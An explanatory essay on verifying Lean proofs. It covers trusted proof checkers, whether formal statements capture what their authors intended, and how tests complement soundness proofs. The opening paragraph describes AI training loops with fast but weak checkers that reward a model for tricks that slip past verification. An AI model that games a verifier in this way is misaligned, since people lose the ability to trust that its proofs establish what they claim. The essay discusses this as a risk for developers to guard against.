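Full checks take time, so developers may skip them during AI training, where they matter most. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, nanoda's developer, Chris Bailey, argued that replaying everything suits high-profile results but is too slow for an AI training loop. A developer who uses a quicker check during training rewards the model for any trick that gets past it. Running comparator on the final proofs would catch some of these tricks, but the model would already have learned them.

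### What the statement means

Comparator can confirm that an AI system proved the statement it was given, but neither it nor any checker can check whether the statement means what its author intended. People therefore have to read the statement, but they don't have to judge every definition inside the proof.

*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) answers a critic of the Riemann proof who objected that a kernel only checks how a proof term is constructed and never tests the reasoning. In a formal proof, these are the same check, because a correctly constructed term is a valid argument. If a condition in the middle of the proof is true of everything, the steps that establish it are trivial, but the conclusion still follows. The Riemann theorem has no hypotheses, so a badly chosen definition inside the proof can't weaken it.

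A bad definition in the statement can make a true theorem useless. For example, a theorem that every number satisfying some condition is prime is true but useless if no number satisfies the condition. Similarly, *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* points out that a theorem about products is worthless if the definition doesn't describe multiplication. Reviewers therefore have to read everything that the statement refers to.

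Statements about software are especially hard to get right. Slides from Lean (2026) report that a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data, provided that the data isn't larger than a chosen limit. This guarantee is useful, but two programs that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, or other programs to be able to read it. The Lean version also passed a test suite, and tests can check these properties.

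### What tests add to a proof

Tests can check what a soundness proof assumes. Lean 4.33.0, for instance, introduced a mathematical definition of floating-point numbers, the approximate decimals that computers calculate with. Compiled programs still use the processor's arithmetic, and a proof about the definition cannot show that the processor agrees with it. According to the Lean Language Reference, the developers compared the two on cases from Berkeley TestFloat, a public collection. Their new code for converting decimals also passes more than five million tests.

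Generated lambda terms can test a verified checker in the same way, because each test goes through the parser, the compiled code and the part that reports the result. If a checker with a complete soundness proof accepted K as a proof of A → (B → B), the error would have to be outside the soundness proof, in the formal rules, the assumptions, or the software and hardware around the checker. A tester could run a few thousand pairs of terms and formulas in seconds on every new computer or compiler version.

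Tests are also useful after every change to the code. A change can invalidate a soundness proof, and repairing the proof may take weeks. Until then, the old tests can at least show whether a known bug has returned. Cai and colleagues reduced the repair work for Keel by storing its rules for rewriting formulas as data, which most checkers don't do. Adding a rule to Keel therefore requires only a proof of that rule.

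Above all, known-good tests reveal false rejections, which a soundness proof doesn't rule out because a checker that rejects every file is still sound. Lean4lean takes 40 minutes to check Mathlib and accepts all of it, but it rejects six other valid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena after about a second each. A developer who starts with small tests like these finds out almost immediately that a new checker is too strict. Terms generated from the simply typed calculus suit the first round of testing because the checker only needs to support functions and applications, not datatypes, universe levels or Lean's other features.
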